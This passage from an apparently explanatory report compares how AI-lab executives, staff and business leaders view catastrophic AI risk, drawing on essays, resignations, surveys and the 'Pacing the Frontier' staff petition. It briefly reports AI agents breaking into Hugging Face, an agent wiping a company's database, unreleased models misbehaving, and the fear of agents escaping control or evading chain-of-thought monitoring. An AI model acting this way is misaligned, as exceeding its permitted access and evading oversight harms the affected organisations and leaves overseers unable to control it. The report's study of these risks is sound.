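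No satisfactory theory explains how models generalise, so developers have to check each model by observing it. OpenAI does this mainly by reading the chain of thought, a method that is becoming less reliable. Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted compulsory safety standards for continued development, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until those standards existed.

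Pachocki's strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026) called this circular in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, because the answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument can work if criminals or careless rivals will have strong models anyway. But Pachocki himself says OpenAI would find it hard to verify that the defending model was aligned. The argument therefore depends on whether developers can make a defending model trustworthy before somebody else builds a dangerous one.

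"For much longer" also leaves the timing open. OpenAI had paused some training after the Hugging Face incident, and Pachocki wrote that the company would hold back further scaling as needed. Yet Nolan reported that two days after the essay, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. The essay is good evidence that a senior executive recognises the danger, but Pachocki does not say in it how much danger would make him stop.

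### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. By the next day, his post had more than 115 million views.

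Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

His complaint about the companies was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web pointed out that he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would have to cut corners later if the race continued, and thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing ahead.

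Coxon, the researcher who resigned, and Amodei, the chief executive of the company he left, had very similar fears about the near future. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already" (quoted by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). On September 13 he told NBC that he expected AI capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. A day earlier, in his essay on pacing, Amodei had given almost the same period for a group of agents that could take over the internet.

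Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly backed Coxon within hours, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within the next decade at above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, then wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years.

These replies support Coxon's account of what people inside the companies believe. They give weaker support to his claim about softened language, because neither man described an executive saying one thing to a reporter and another to colleagues. Coxon named no executives and had been at Anthropic for only four months. VandeHei and Allen wrote that they had spoken for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded increasingly "spooked", but they did not say how many were executives.

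Executives could also soften their public tone without lowering their estimates of the risk. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people should avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and criticised sensational language. In the June interview he said that people making decisions for others should respond as calmly as a surgeon. An executive who follows this advice may sound much more frightened in private than in public while believing the same thing.

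### Do leaders exaggerate the danger or play it down?

In contrast to what Coxon described, critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating AI's dangers to raise their valuations, and of inviting regulation that would benefit them as the dominant companies. Warning that a product could end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and small rivals may struggle to afford to comply with new rules. Quartz observed that Amodei's January essay read partly as a "positioning statement".

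Chief executives may understate their fears in public because voicing them could scare off customers and politicians, or make the executives look like cranks. Amodei told CBS News in September that the industry had "lied" about AI risks, which fits this explanation, although the accusation also makes him look honest.

The two hypotheses make different predictions.

| Evidence | If leaders overstate the danger | If leaders understate it |
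|---|---|---|
| Statements from before they had products to sell | Little sign of fear | Blunter than later statements |
| Private messages | Calmer than public statements | More fearful than public statements |
| Months before a stock listing | Louder warnings, if fear attracts investors | Quieter warnings |

The early record is strong evidence that leaders did not invent the danger to sell chatbots. Legg gave his estimate in 2011, three years before Google bought DeepMind, and Altman published his warning before OpenAI existed. Amodei said in July 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, that he saw no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told Congress in 2018 that nobody knew how hard it would be to make AGI follow its operators' values.

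Even then, these people needed to attract donors and researchers, and a grave warning made their work seem important. AI Impacts also cautions that its collection probably has a strong selection bias, both in the people it quotes and in the remarks it includes. A person can also sincerely hold a belief for years and later exaggerate it.

The early record gives the understatement hypothesis mixed support. Altman was blunter in 2015 than in 2025, as the hypothesis predicts, but Amodei has not become less blunt. He first said he saw no reason why a catastrophe was impossible, and later gave it a chance of up to one in four.

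Private messages should be more revealing, and Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made some of them public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. In 2016 Musk told Altman and Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, objected that a proposed company structure could give Musk absolute control over AGI.

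So the founders took powerful AI seriously when they had no public audience. But in these messages they mainly feared that the wrong person would control AI, rather than that it would escape everyone's control. Altman also had a motive for what he wrote, since he was trying to win over a rich potential backer who had publicly compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. Lawyers also select the messages that support their case. The emails are too old to show whether executives' private fears in 2026 differed from their public statements, and none gives a probability that can be compared with Amodei's.

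Anthropic's stock listing is a more recent test. The company had filed confidentially in June 2026 and was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October when Hubinger and Marks spoke out. Many people took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder or "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that the post might complicate the listing. Amodei called for the industry to slow down that week, and on the day of the listing in November he said that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, according to *The making of Anthropic*.

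Amodei kept warning about AI risk in public, which counts against a simple version of the understatement hypothesis. Marketing could explain louder warnings, but a promise to hold back the product is an odd way to attract investors. Even executives with no strong view of a danger also have a legal motive to mention it, because a company whose executives had publicly dismissed it could face awkward questions from investors after listing.

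The marketing theory doesn't fit Coxon well. He resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned OpenAI equity, but calling OpenAI irresponsible was unlikely to raise its value.

The claim that companies want regulation to shut out rivals is harder to test. OpenAI has reportedly tried to weaken proposals for compulsory audits, and the New York legislator Alex Bores criticised it for doing so. Those reported efforts are evidence against the claim in OpenAI's case. Anthropic has openly advocated regulation, but a company would do that whether it feared AI or wanted to burden its competitors. Sceptics have incentives too. Nvidia sells the chips, so Huang has a commercial reason to reassure people.

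The evidence suggests that the leaders who warn of catastrophe believe what they say and adjust their language to their audience. Coxon's testimony and Altman's more cheerful period give some support to the idea that leaders understate the risk. Marketing may affect how and when leaders repeat a warning, but it does not explain well why they believe it.

### How close leaders are to named senior staff

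The figures that leaders give in public are close to those of the few senior researchers who have named one.

| Person | Position | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 10–25% | Collapse of civilisation |
| Elon Musk | Founder, xAI | Up to 20% | "Doom" |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
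| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |

Amodei and Hubinger could agree completely or disagree substantially. If Amodei puts the chance of collapse at 25 percent, thinks half of all collapses would kill everyone, and expects nearly all of those deaths within ten years, his figure for Hubinger's event would be about 12 percent, which matches Hubinger's "above 10 percent". If he puts the chance of collapse at only 10 percent, his figure for extinction can't be higher than that, and on the same assumptions it would be about 5 percent, at most half of Hubinger's.

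People also move between the groups. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". He also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano now oversees the executives as a board member, but he formed his views as a safety researcher.

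The biggest problem with comparing public figures is that it leaves out everyone who keeps quiet. Suppose a company has ten executives. Two put the risk at 20 percent and say so in interviews, while eight put it at 1 percent and say nothing. Outsiders would think the executives' estimate was 20 percent, although the average across all ten is 4.8 percent. If Coxon is right about private fear, the public estimate could instead be too low, because the silent executives are more worried than those who talk. The employees who speak out are also unrepresentative, since Hubinger, Marks and Nanda all work on safety.

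Comparing executives with employees is most informative at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several researchers have spoken about the same technology within a few months of each other. They seem to agree that the danger is grave and close. But Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence about other companies. In their September warnings, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki gave no probability that could be compared with a colleague's.

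## Executives and staff at companies that use AI

Leaders and staff of several ranks at banks, retailers and manufacturers have answered the same survey questions about AI, but the frontier companies have no such surveys. Leaders are usually more optimistic about AI than their staff. However, the questions are nearly always about work, and the few polls of business leaders about the end of humanity don't include their employees.

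### The optimism gap

The best-known figures come from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI. Its *AI at Work* (2023) surveyed 12,898 people in 18 countries about how they felt about AI's impact on work. The table shows the share of people at each rank who put optimism or concern among their top two feelings, and the share who regularly used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images).

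| | Leaders | Managers | Frontline employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 62% | 54% | 42% |
| Concern | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Regular use of generative AI | 80% | 46% | 20% |

Optimism was one of the top two feelings about AI for 62 percent of leaders and 42 percent of frontline employees. The remaining frontline employees were not necessarily pessimistic, because someone whose top two feelings were curiosity and confidence would count as neither optimistic nor concerned.

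Familiarity with AI may account for much of the 20-point gap in optimism between leaders and frontline employees. Sixty-two percent of regular users named optimism among their top two feelings, compared with 55 percent of rare users and 36 percent of people who had never tried the tools. If optimism depended only on how often people used AI, about 59 percent of leaders and 45 percent of frontline employees would have been optimistic, a difference of 14 points. This calculation is rough, and cause and effect may run the other way, since people who already liked AI were probably quicker to try it.

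Later waves of the survey cast doubt on familiarity as the main explanation. BCG's *AI at Work* (2024) found that 50 percent of leaders and 33 percent of frontline employees were confident about generative AI. The latest wave, BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), surveyed 11,749 people, about a third from each rank. By then 93 percent of leaders and 74 percent of frontline employees used AI regularly, so the difference in use had shrunk from 60 points to 19.

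The 2026 results do not break optimism down by rank. Among regular users of AI, however, 77 percent of leaders said they had enjoyed their work more since adopting it, compared with 65 percent of managers and 57 percent of frontline employees. That is another 20-point gap between leaders and frontline employees, this time among regular users only. "Frontline" here means office workers who manage nobody, so the survey leaves out drivers, cleaners and warehouse staff, who might feel differently.

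Personal benefit explains this better than familiarity does. Among regular users, 60 percent of leaders said AI saved them at least a full workday each week, compared with 42 percent of frontline employees. Top executives' careers also depend on the technology. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) describes another BCG survey, in which half of chief executives believed their job depended on getting AI right that year, and calls their optimism "a survival instinct". Employees worry instead that AI will eliminate their jobs, which 36 percent of BCG's respondents thought likely in 2023. Both groups may be judging their own prospects quite accurately.

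Leaders and frontline employees differed more in their trust in management than in their optimism. In 2023, 68 percent of leaders were confident that their company used AI responsibly, while 29 percent of frontline employees thought it had taken adequate measures to do so. BCG (2026) reported that 28 percent of frontline employees saw a strong connection between what leaders said about AI and what the company did. Employees of frontier AI companies have made similar complaints, though the distrust here probably concerns everyday uses of AI.

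The gap between ranks disappeared on one question in the 2026 survey. When asked to name their three main AI concerns for the next two to three years, 46 percent of leaders, 47 percent of managers and 46 percent of frontline employees included accountability. Unlike job satisfaction, accountability is a problem for the whole company, and people of every rank seem to notice it.

### Smaller and more independent comparisons

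BCG has a commercial interest in its findings, since it recommends more training and clearer strategy and sells help with both. Independent surveys have also compared answers by rank, but their methods are much weaker.

*The AI Divide at Work* (Liebowitz, Ko and Eszes, 2026) describes a 25-question pilot survey of workers, managers and executives in the United States and Hungary. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, published the article in September 2026. The researchers sent the survey to alumni, students and business contacts of Corvinus University of Budapest, where two of them work. Workers made up 49 percent of the respondents, and managers and executives made up the rest. This is a convenience sample, meaning that the researchers asked people who were easy to reach, and the article does not say how many people responded.

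The survey measured what executives and staff valued when a company adopts AI and how closely their perceptions matched. Liebowitz and colleagues recommend that employers explain their plans openly to reduce employees' fear of replacement, and report that employees want to be able to override an AI system's recommendations. In separate interviews, executives at leading Hungarian companies focused on governance, data and practical uses. One expected office workers to change how they think rather than lose their jobs entirely. The study provides evidence about what managers and workers discuss when an office adopts AI, but it was not designed to measure how either group sees catastrophic risk.

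Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of business, runs a larger series of surveys of corporate leaders, investors and the American public. In its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026), 84 percent of corporate leaders said AI had improved job satisfaction, compared with 43 percent of members of the public who have jobs and use AI.

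That 41-point gap may be too large. The same report also gives 84 percent as the share of leaders who think AI *will* improve job satisfaction, so it may be comparing leaders' forecast with workers' experience. Half of the public shared that forecast, which narrows the gap to 34 points. Only 25 percent of leaders reported a measurable improvement in employee satisfaction at their own organisation, down from 37 percent in the previous wave.

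The leaders in that survey worked at organisations with at least 500 employees, while the workers could have come from organisations of any size. The comparison may therefore use answers from people at very small firms to represent staff at large ones.

### Why workplace optimism is a poor guide to fear of catastrophe

Workplace risks fall on only some people. If a bank automates its call centre, the clerks may lose their jobs while the head of operations earns a bonus, so they can feel very differently about the software even if they agree on what it will do. The main reason for that disagreement does not apply to human extinction, which would kill them all.

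Clerks at companies that use AI see the system's mistakes every day, while executives see what it saves. Neither group learns much from this about whether people could keep control of an AI far more capable than themselves. Staff at frontier AI companies are in a different position because some of them have watched unreleased models misbehave.

A person's general mood about AI might still affect their answers to both kinds of question. Suppose, hypothetically, that at every rank 10 percent of optimists and 20 percent of everyone else fear extinction. With BCG's 2023 figures for optimism, 13.8 percent of leaders and 15.8 percent of frontline employees would fear it, a gap of only two points compared with 20 points for optimism. The gap in fear would be large only if optimists almost never feared extinction and other people often did. The optimistic AI researchers in the 2023 survey did not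 fit that pattern, since many of them also saw a real chance of disaster.

### How much to spend on safety

Just Capital's surveys address danger more directly by asking about spending on AI safety. The first wave, reported in *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), covered 111 corporate executives, 98 investors and analysts, and 2,052 US adults between September 27 and November 14, 2025. Executives were more likely to say they planned to spend 1 to 5 percent of their total AI investment on safety, while investors and the public wanted companies to spend more than 5 percent.

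It is unclear whether the executives were describing real budgets. The report's text refers to what they plan to spend, but the heading above the results refers to what companies *should* spend. CNBC's *AI's potential excites executives and investors, but general public remains skeptical* also treats the answers as opinions about what companies should do. It reports that 59 percent of leaders favored spending up to 5 percent of AI investment, while roughly 60 percent of investors and half of the public favored spending more than that.

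The difference remained in April 2026, when 54 percent of leaders chose up to 5 percent, while 56 percent of investors and 59 percent of the public chose more. That wave included only 105 leaders, so chance could move their figure by about ten points either way, and the drop from 59 to 54 percent may be due to chance. The gap between leaders and the public is less likely to be, because at most 46 percent of leaders wanted more than 5 percent, 13 points below the public's figure.

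None of the three groups is a perfect sample. Just Capital found the executives through a firm that supplies expert consultants, and the investors in the first wave had all registered for one conference. The April survey of the public included only adults who used AI or had some interest in it, a filter the 2025 report does not mention. This difference might explain part of the rise, from 58 to 70 percent, in the share of the public that expected AI to be good for society. Among executives, the share was 93 percent in the first wave and 90 percent in April.

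"Safety" also means something more ordinary to these executives than it does at Anthropic. In an interview for the 2025 report, the head of technology at a medical device manufacturer said that companies were investing more in safety, citing a firm that trains AI on its own design documents and so had to ask "how are we securing that data? Where is it going?" A company could spend a tenth of its AI budget on such protections without doing anything about the risk of extinction.

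In a separate question, respondents ranked five AI safety risks, including loss of control. Twenty-one percent of leaders and 12 percent of investors placed loss of control first or second. More leaders gave a top-two ranking to disinformation (65 percent) and malicious use (49 percent). The public's rankings were more evenly spread, with about 43 percent placing each of four of the five risks in the top two.

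As with the researchers' greatest worries, a low ranking for loss of control doesn't show that executives dismiss it. "Loss of control" can also describe a small accident. Just Capital thought several safety events had worried investors in early 2026, including the spread of autonomous AI agents, one of which had wiped a company's working database.

### Chief executives on the end of humanity

In June 2023, Yale University's Chief Executive Leadership Institute asked business leaders about the risk of human extinction from AI. Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reports that 119 chief executives answered, including the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. Eight percent said AI could destroy humanity in five years, 34 percent said in ten, and 58 percent said it could never happen and that they were "not worried".

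The 42 percent is not comparable with the 5 percent median from AI researchers. A chief executive could truthfully say that extinction "could" happen within ten years whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or thought it almost certain. Also, none of the reported answers fits someone who expected the danger to arrive in thirty years.

The exact question is uncertain too. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reports that the 42 percent "expected it might" happen within five to ten years, which is a stronger belief than that it could. The two accounts also differ on a related question, and one of them may have the result backwards. Egan reported that 58 percent of the chief executives said the potential catastrophe was *not* overstated. If so, at least 16 percent must have said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that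 people were not exaggerating the catastrophe, which is possible if they took "catastrophe" to mean something milder than extinction. Chief Executive's version does not require this overlap, because it reports that 58 percent said AI could *not* have catastrophic implications.

The sample was small and unusual. Fortune (2023) described the summit as invitation-only, and the guests met online to discuss AI and honour a film director. Even with a random sample of chief executives, the 42 percent would have had a margin of error of about nine points in either direction. The poll also took place weeks after Altman, Amodei and other AI leaders signed the public statement on extinction risk, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage.

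The Yale institute does not seem to have repeated the question. Its next June summit was largely about practical matters such as faster supermarket checkouts and a robot that makes tortilla chips (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024, *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors*). In June 2025 the institute asked its guests whether AI hype had led to overinvestment, and 60 percent thought it had not while 40 percent were concerned (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025, *Dizzying deal delirium*).

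Nobody asked employees of the same companies the 2023 question. Polls of the American public are the nearest substitute, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a much higher figure than Yale's. The difference doesn't show that staff are more afraid than their bosses. The polls were more than three years apart and worded differently, and the later one came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The public also includes retired people, students and chief executives.

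### Technology chiefs who are hopeful and worried

Gartner, a research and advisory firm that sells its services to technology managers, asked better questions. Its *CIOs and AI fears* reports a poll of 114 chief information officers, the executives who run a company's computer systems. The page is undated, but the poll must have taken place after May 2023, because it quotes that month's statement on extinction risk.

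Sixty-nine percent of respondents expected AI to have a mainly positive influence on humanity in their lifetimes, and 11 percent expected a negative one. Yet 90 percent had at least some worry about losing control of advanced AI systems, though half of all respondents were only slightly worried. Seventy-nine percent had some fear that AI would disrupt the global workforce.

Gartner then defined an existential threat and asked respondents how concerned they were that AI posed one. Nineteen percent were not concerned and 72 percent were slightly or moderately concerned, which leaves about 9 percent who were more concerned. Even so, 67 percent agreed completely or somewhat that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 20 percent disagreed.

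Since 69 percent were optimistic and 67 percent agreed with the statement, at least 36 percent were in both groups. These executives would appear optimistic in a survey like BCG's but alarmed in a news story about extinction. Many of them also supported making the danger a global priority though they were only mildly worried about it, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

Gartner's sample is as small as Yale's, and its respondents belong to an online community that Gartner runs. The poll has no answers from junior staff, so it cannot show a gap between ranks.

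### What company directors worry about

Surveys of directors mostly measure whether and how often boards discuss AI. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a membership body for American board members, polls directors of public companies every year. In its *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, more than 62 percent said their full board now set aside time to discuss AI. The consultancy Protiviti and BoardProspects, a recruitment marketplace for directors, surveyed 772 directors and senior executives worldwide in late 2025. They found that only 26 percent of directors discussed AI at every board meeting (Protiviti, *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*). These figures are weak evidence of how worried directors are, because boards may use the time to discuss how to make money from AI.

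Directors ranked the economy as their top concern in two surveys. Economic volatility came first in NACD's *Boards Prioritize Strategic Execution, Technology and People Heading into 2026* (2025), and an economic downturn came first in Diligent's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026). Diligent sells software to boards and ran its survey of more than 200 directors with the magazine Corporate Board Member. Both surveys asked about threats to the company in the coming year, so the answers are weak evidence of what directors think about the risk of extinction from AI.

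In early 2026 the Conference Board, a business research group, found that chief executives for the first time saw AI as the biggest risk to their industries, ahead of geopolitical turmoil and cyberattacks. But CIO Dive reported that in the same survey their confidence rose, and the share planning to increase capital spending went from 22 to 35 percent. When chief executives call AI a risk, they may mean that competitors could use it to take their customers, and that fear may lead them to buy more AI.

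Directors also depend on the information they receive, and NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* found gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need. NACD also reported that directors want reports that look further ahead. Fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI and related changes would affect their company's workforce plans. If a board has not yet worked out what AI means for hiring, its silence about extinction more likely reflects a crowded agenda than a considered view that the risk is small.

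## What staff petitions show about agreement with management

Employees of frontier AI companies have stated some of their policy preferences by signing public letters. Their signatures are only weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees, including several executives, asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown. Five months earlier, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter to their own leaders, which is a better test of whether staff and management disagree.

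### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, so society might need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow frontier development as a whole. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

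The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. ABC30's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstated their request. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The statement doesn't specify the tools. Nolan reported that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta who signed the statement, called pacing a heavy-handed measure that the world may never need. She wanted people to design it before a crisis because a rushed version could do more harm than good.

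A group of state lawmakers that includes Alex Bores has since made a stronger demand. According to a California State Senate press release, they want frontier companies to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with outside bodies to verify it. An employee could sign the July statement and still oppose this demand.

### How many people signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day it came out. It had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of all the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, for example at Thinking Machines or Microsoft. Most of those who gave a job title were researchers or engineers, but recruiters and salespeople signed too.

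The number of signatures reached 1,224 the next day and 1,273 on July 30, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put it at 1,324 by August 2. Most of the signatures appeared on the first day, so the organisers had probably gathered them privately beforehand. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Whether an employee signed may have depended partly on whether anyone had sent them the text.

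On the evening of July 28, Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided the number of signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) published the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The last column of the table updates them to August 2, assuming that later signatories were spread across the companies in the same proportions as the first 1,134.

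| Company | Signatures, July 28 | Employees on LinkedIn | Signing rate | Estimated rate, August 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 2.2% |

The update can't be far wrong, because Anthropic's signing rate would be only 13 percent even if all 190 people who signed after the first 1,134 worked there.

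The headcounts are a bigger source of error. LinkedIn relies on people to say where they work, so its totals can include contractors and people who have left. If OpenAI had half as many employees as LinkedIn lists, its rate would be 6.7 percent. For Google, Trask's headcount seems to cover only DeepMind, but the signatories came from all over the company and included a security officer in its cloud business. Google employs well over 100,000 people, which would put its rate below 0.2 percent.

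### What a signing rate proves

If 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, then at least about that share were willing to back the request. The signing rate doesn't show how many others supported it, because people who didn't sign may have been unaware of the statement or wary of signing, rather than opposed.

Some employees may not sign a letter because they don't know about it, even when it makes the news. When Google employees protested against a military contract in April 2026, a DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues didn't know about the protest letter because there was no internal communication about it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Caution may also keep people from signing. Almost a quarter of the first people to sign "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names, even though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed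 it.

The signing rate is the share of employees who support the request, multiplied by the share of those supporters who hear about it, multiplied by the share of those who sign. Suppose that half of the supporters at Anthropic heard about the statement and a third of them signed. Only one supporter in six would appear on the list, and true support would be about 59 percent. If instead 80 percent heard about it and 60 percent of them signed, true support would be about 20 percent. The published figures fit both cases equally well.

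Signing rates are also an unreliable way to compare support between companies. Anthropic's rate was about three times OpenAI's, but support could be equal if supporters at Anthropic were three times as likely to hear about the request and sign it. This is possible because Anthropic's chief executive signed and OpenAI's did not. Anthropic's staff probably do support pacing more, since the company attracts people who worry about AI, but the signing rates can't show how much more.

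A staff letter can attract signatures from far more than 10 percent of employees. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed one demanding Sam Altman's return as chief executive. However, far fewer people will sign a request to the government than a letter about the future of their own workplace.

### Leaders on the list

Senior people signed at a much higher rate than ordinary employees. The table shows the best-known signatories from each company and whether the company endorsed the statement.

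| Company | Chief executive | Other senior signatories | Company endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei signed | Co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman did not sign | Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen, head of safety Saachi Jain | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis not among the reported signatories | Chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, safety and alignment head Anca Dragan | None known |
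| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg not among the reported signatories | Chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, vice president Dawn Song, alignment director Summer Yue | None known |

At least five of Anthropic's eight founders signed. If founders had signed at the same rate as the rest of the company, the expected number would be less than one. At OpenAI, the two most senior research executives signed, while about one in thirty employees did.

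The high signing rate among leaders fits Samuel Marks's claim that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority, but it is weak evidence for it. Leaders may have signed at a high rate mostly because the organisers asked them personally. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and a chief scientist's name helps a campaign more than a junior engineer's. Executives also have less reason to fear what their managers will think.

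The statement revealed a split within Meta's management. On the day Meta's chief scientist, Zhao, signed it, Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. On this question, Zhao was closer to the 62 Meta employees on the first day's list of signatories than to Zuckerberg.

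### Did staff and management want the same thing?

The statement's signatories, from the chief executive down to recruiters, agree that the world should have a way to slow AI down. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such a strong consensus among rival companies was a warning people should heed. But the statement was a poor test of whether employees agree with their leaders about anything beyond that.

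Management had already taken the same position or helped write the petition. On June 4, almost eight weeks before the petition came out, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman told reporters the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributed that help to OpenAI's researchers, who might have been acting on their own initiative rather than for the company. Either way, OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed were not defying their executives.

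The two companies' endorsements also differed in tone. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman, who did not sign, said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. He wanted governments, rather than any one company, to control the tools and decide when to use them.

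The signatories also disagreed with one another. Seventy of the first 1,134 left public comments, and some wanted far more than the request they had signed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon.

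Others signed with reservations. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the pace of AI development was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped any such tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research.

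The list would look the same whether 300 or 700 out of 1,000 signatories wanted to slow down this year and the rest only wanted the option to do so. Amodei and Jacob Coxon both signed in July, and six weeks later Coxon resigned from Amodei's company in protest.

A few comments show how employees see their leaders. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that most industry leaders see an "uncomfortably high probability" of things going terribly wrong, but that competition keeps companies from doing much about catastrophic risks. Swante Scholz, also at Google, worried that his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Both men criticize what companies do under pressure, and Wolverton assumes that leaders already see the danger.

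### Too soft, or too convenient?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, welcomed the statement but thought it played down the danger. The statement opens with the idea that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers promising that a bridge will improve commutes while experts argue over whether its chance of collapse is closer to 10 or 90 percent. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because a politician could read it as hacking while a signatory reads it as the end of humanity. He would have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research got out of control.

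Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the vague wording as necessary to get so many signatures. He thought many people would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop". If he is right, the statement drew so many signatures partly because it called for so little. Outsiders might have learned more about what employees believe from a blunter statement with 300 names.

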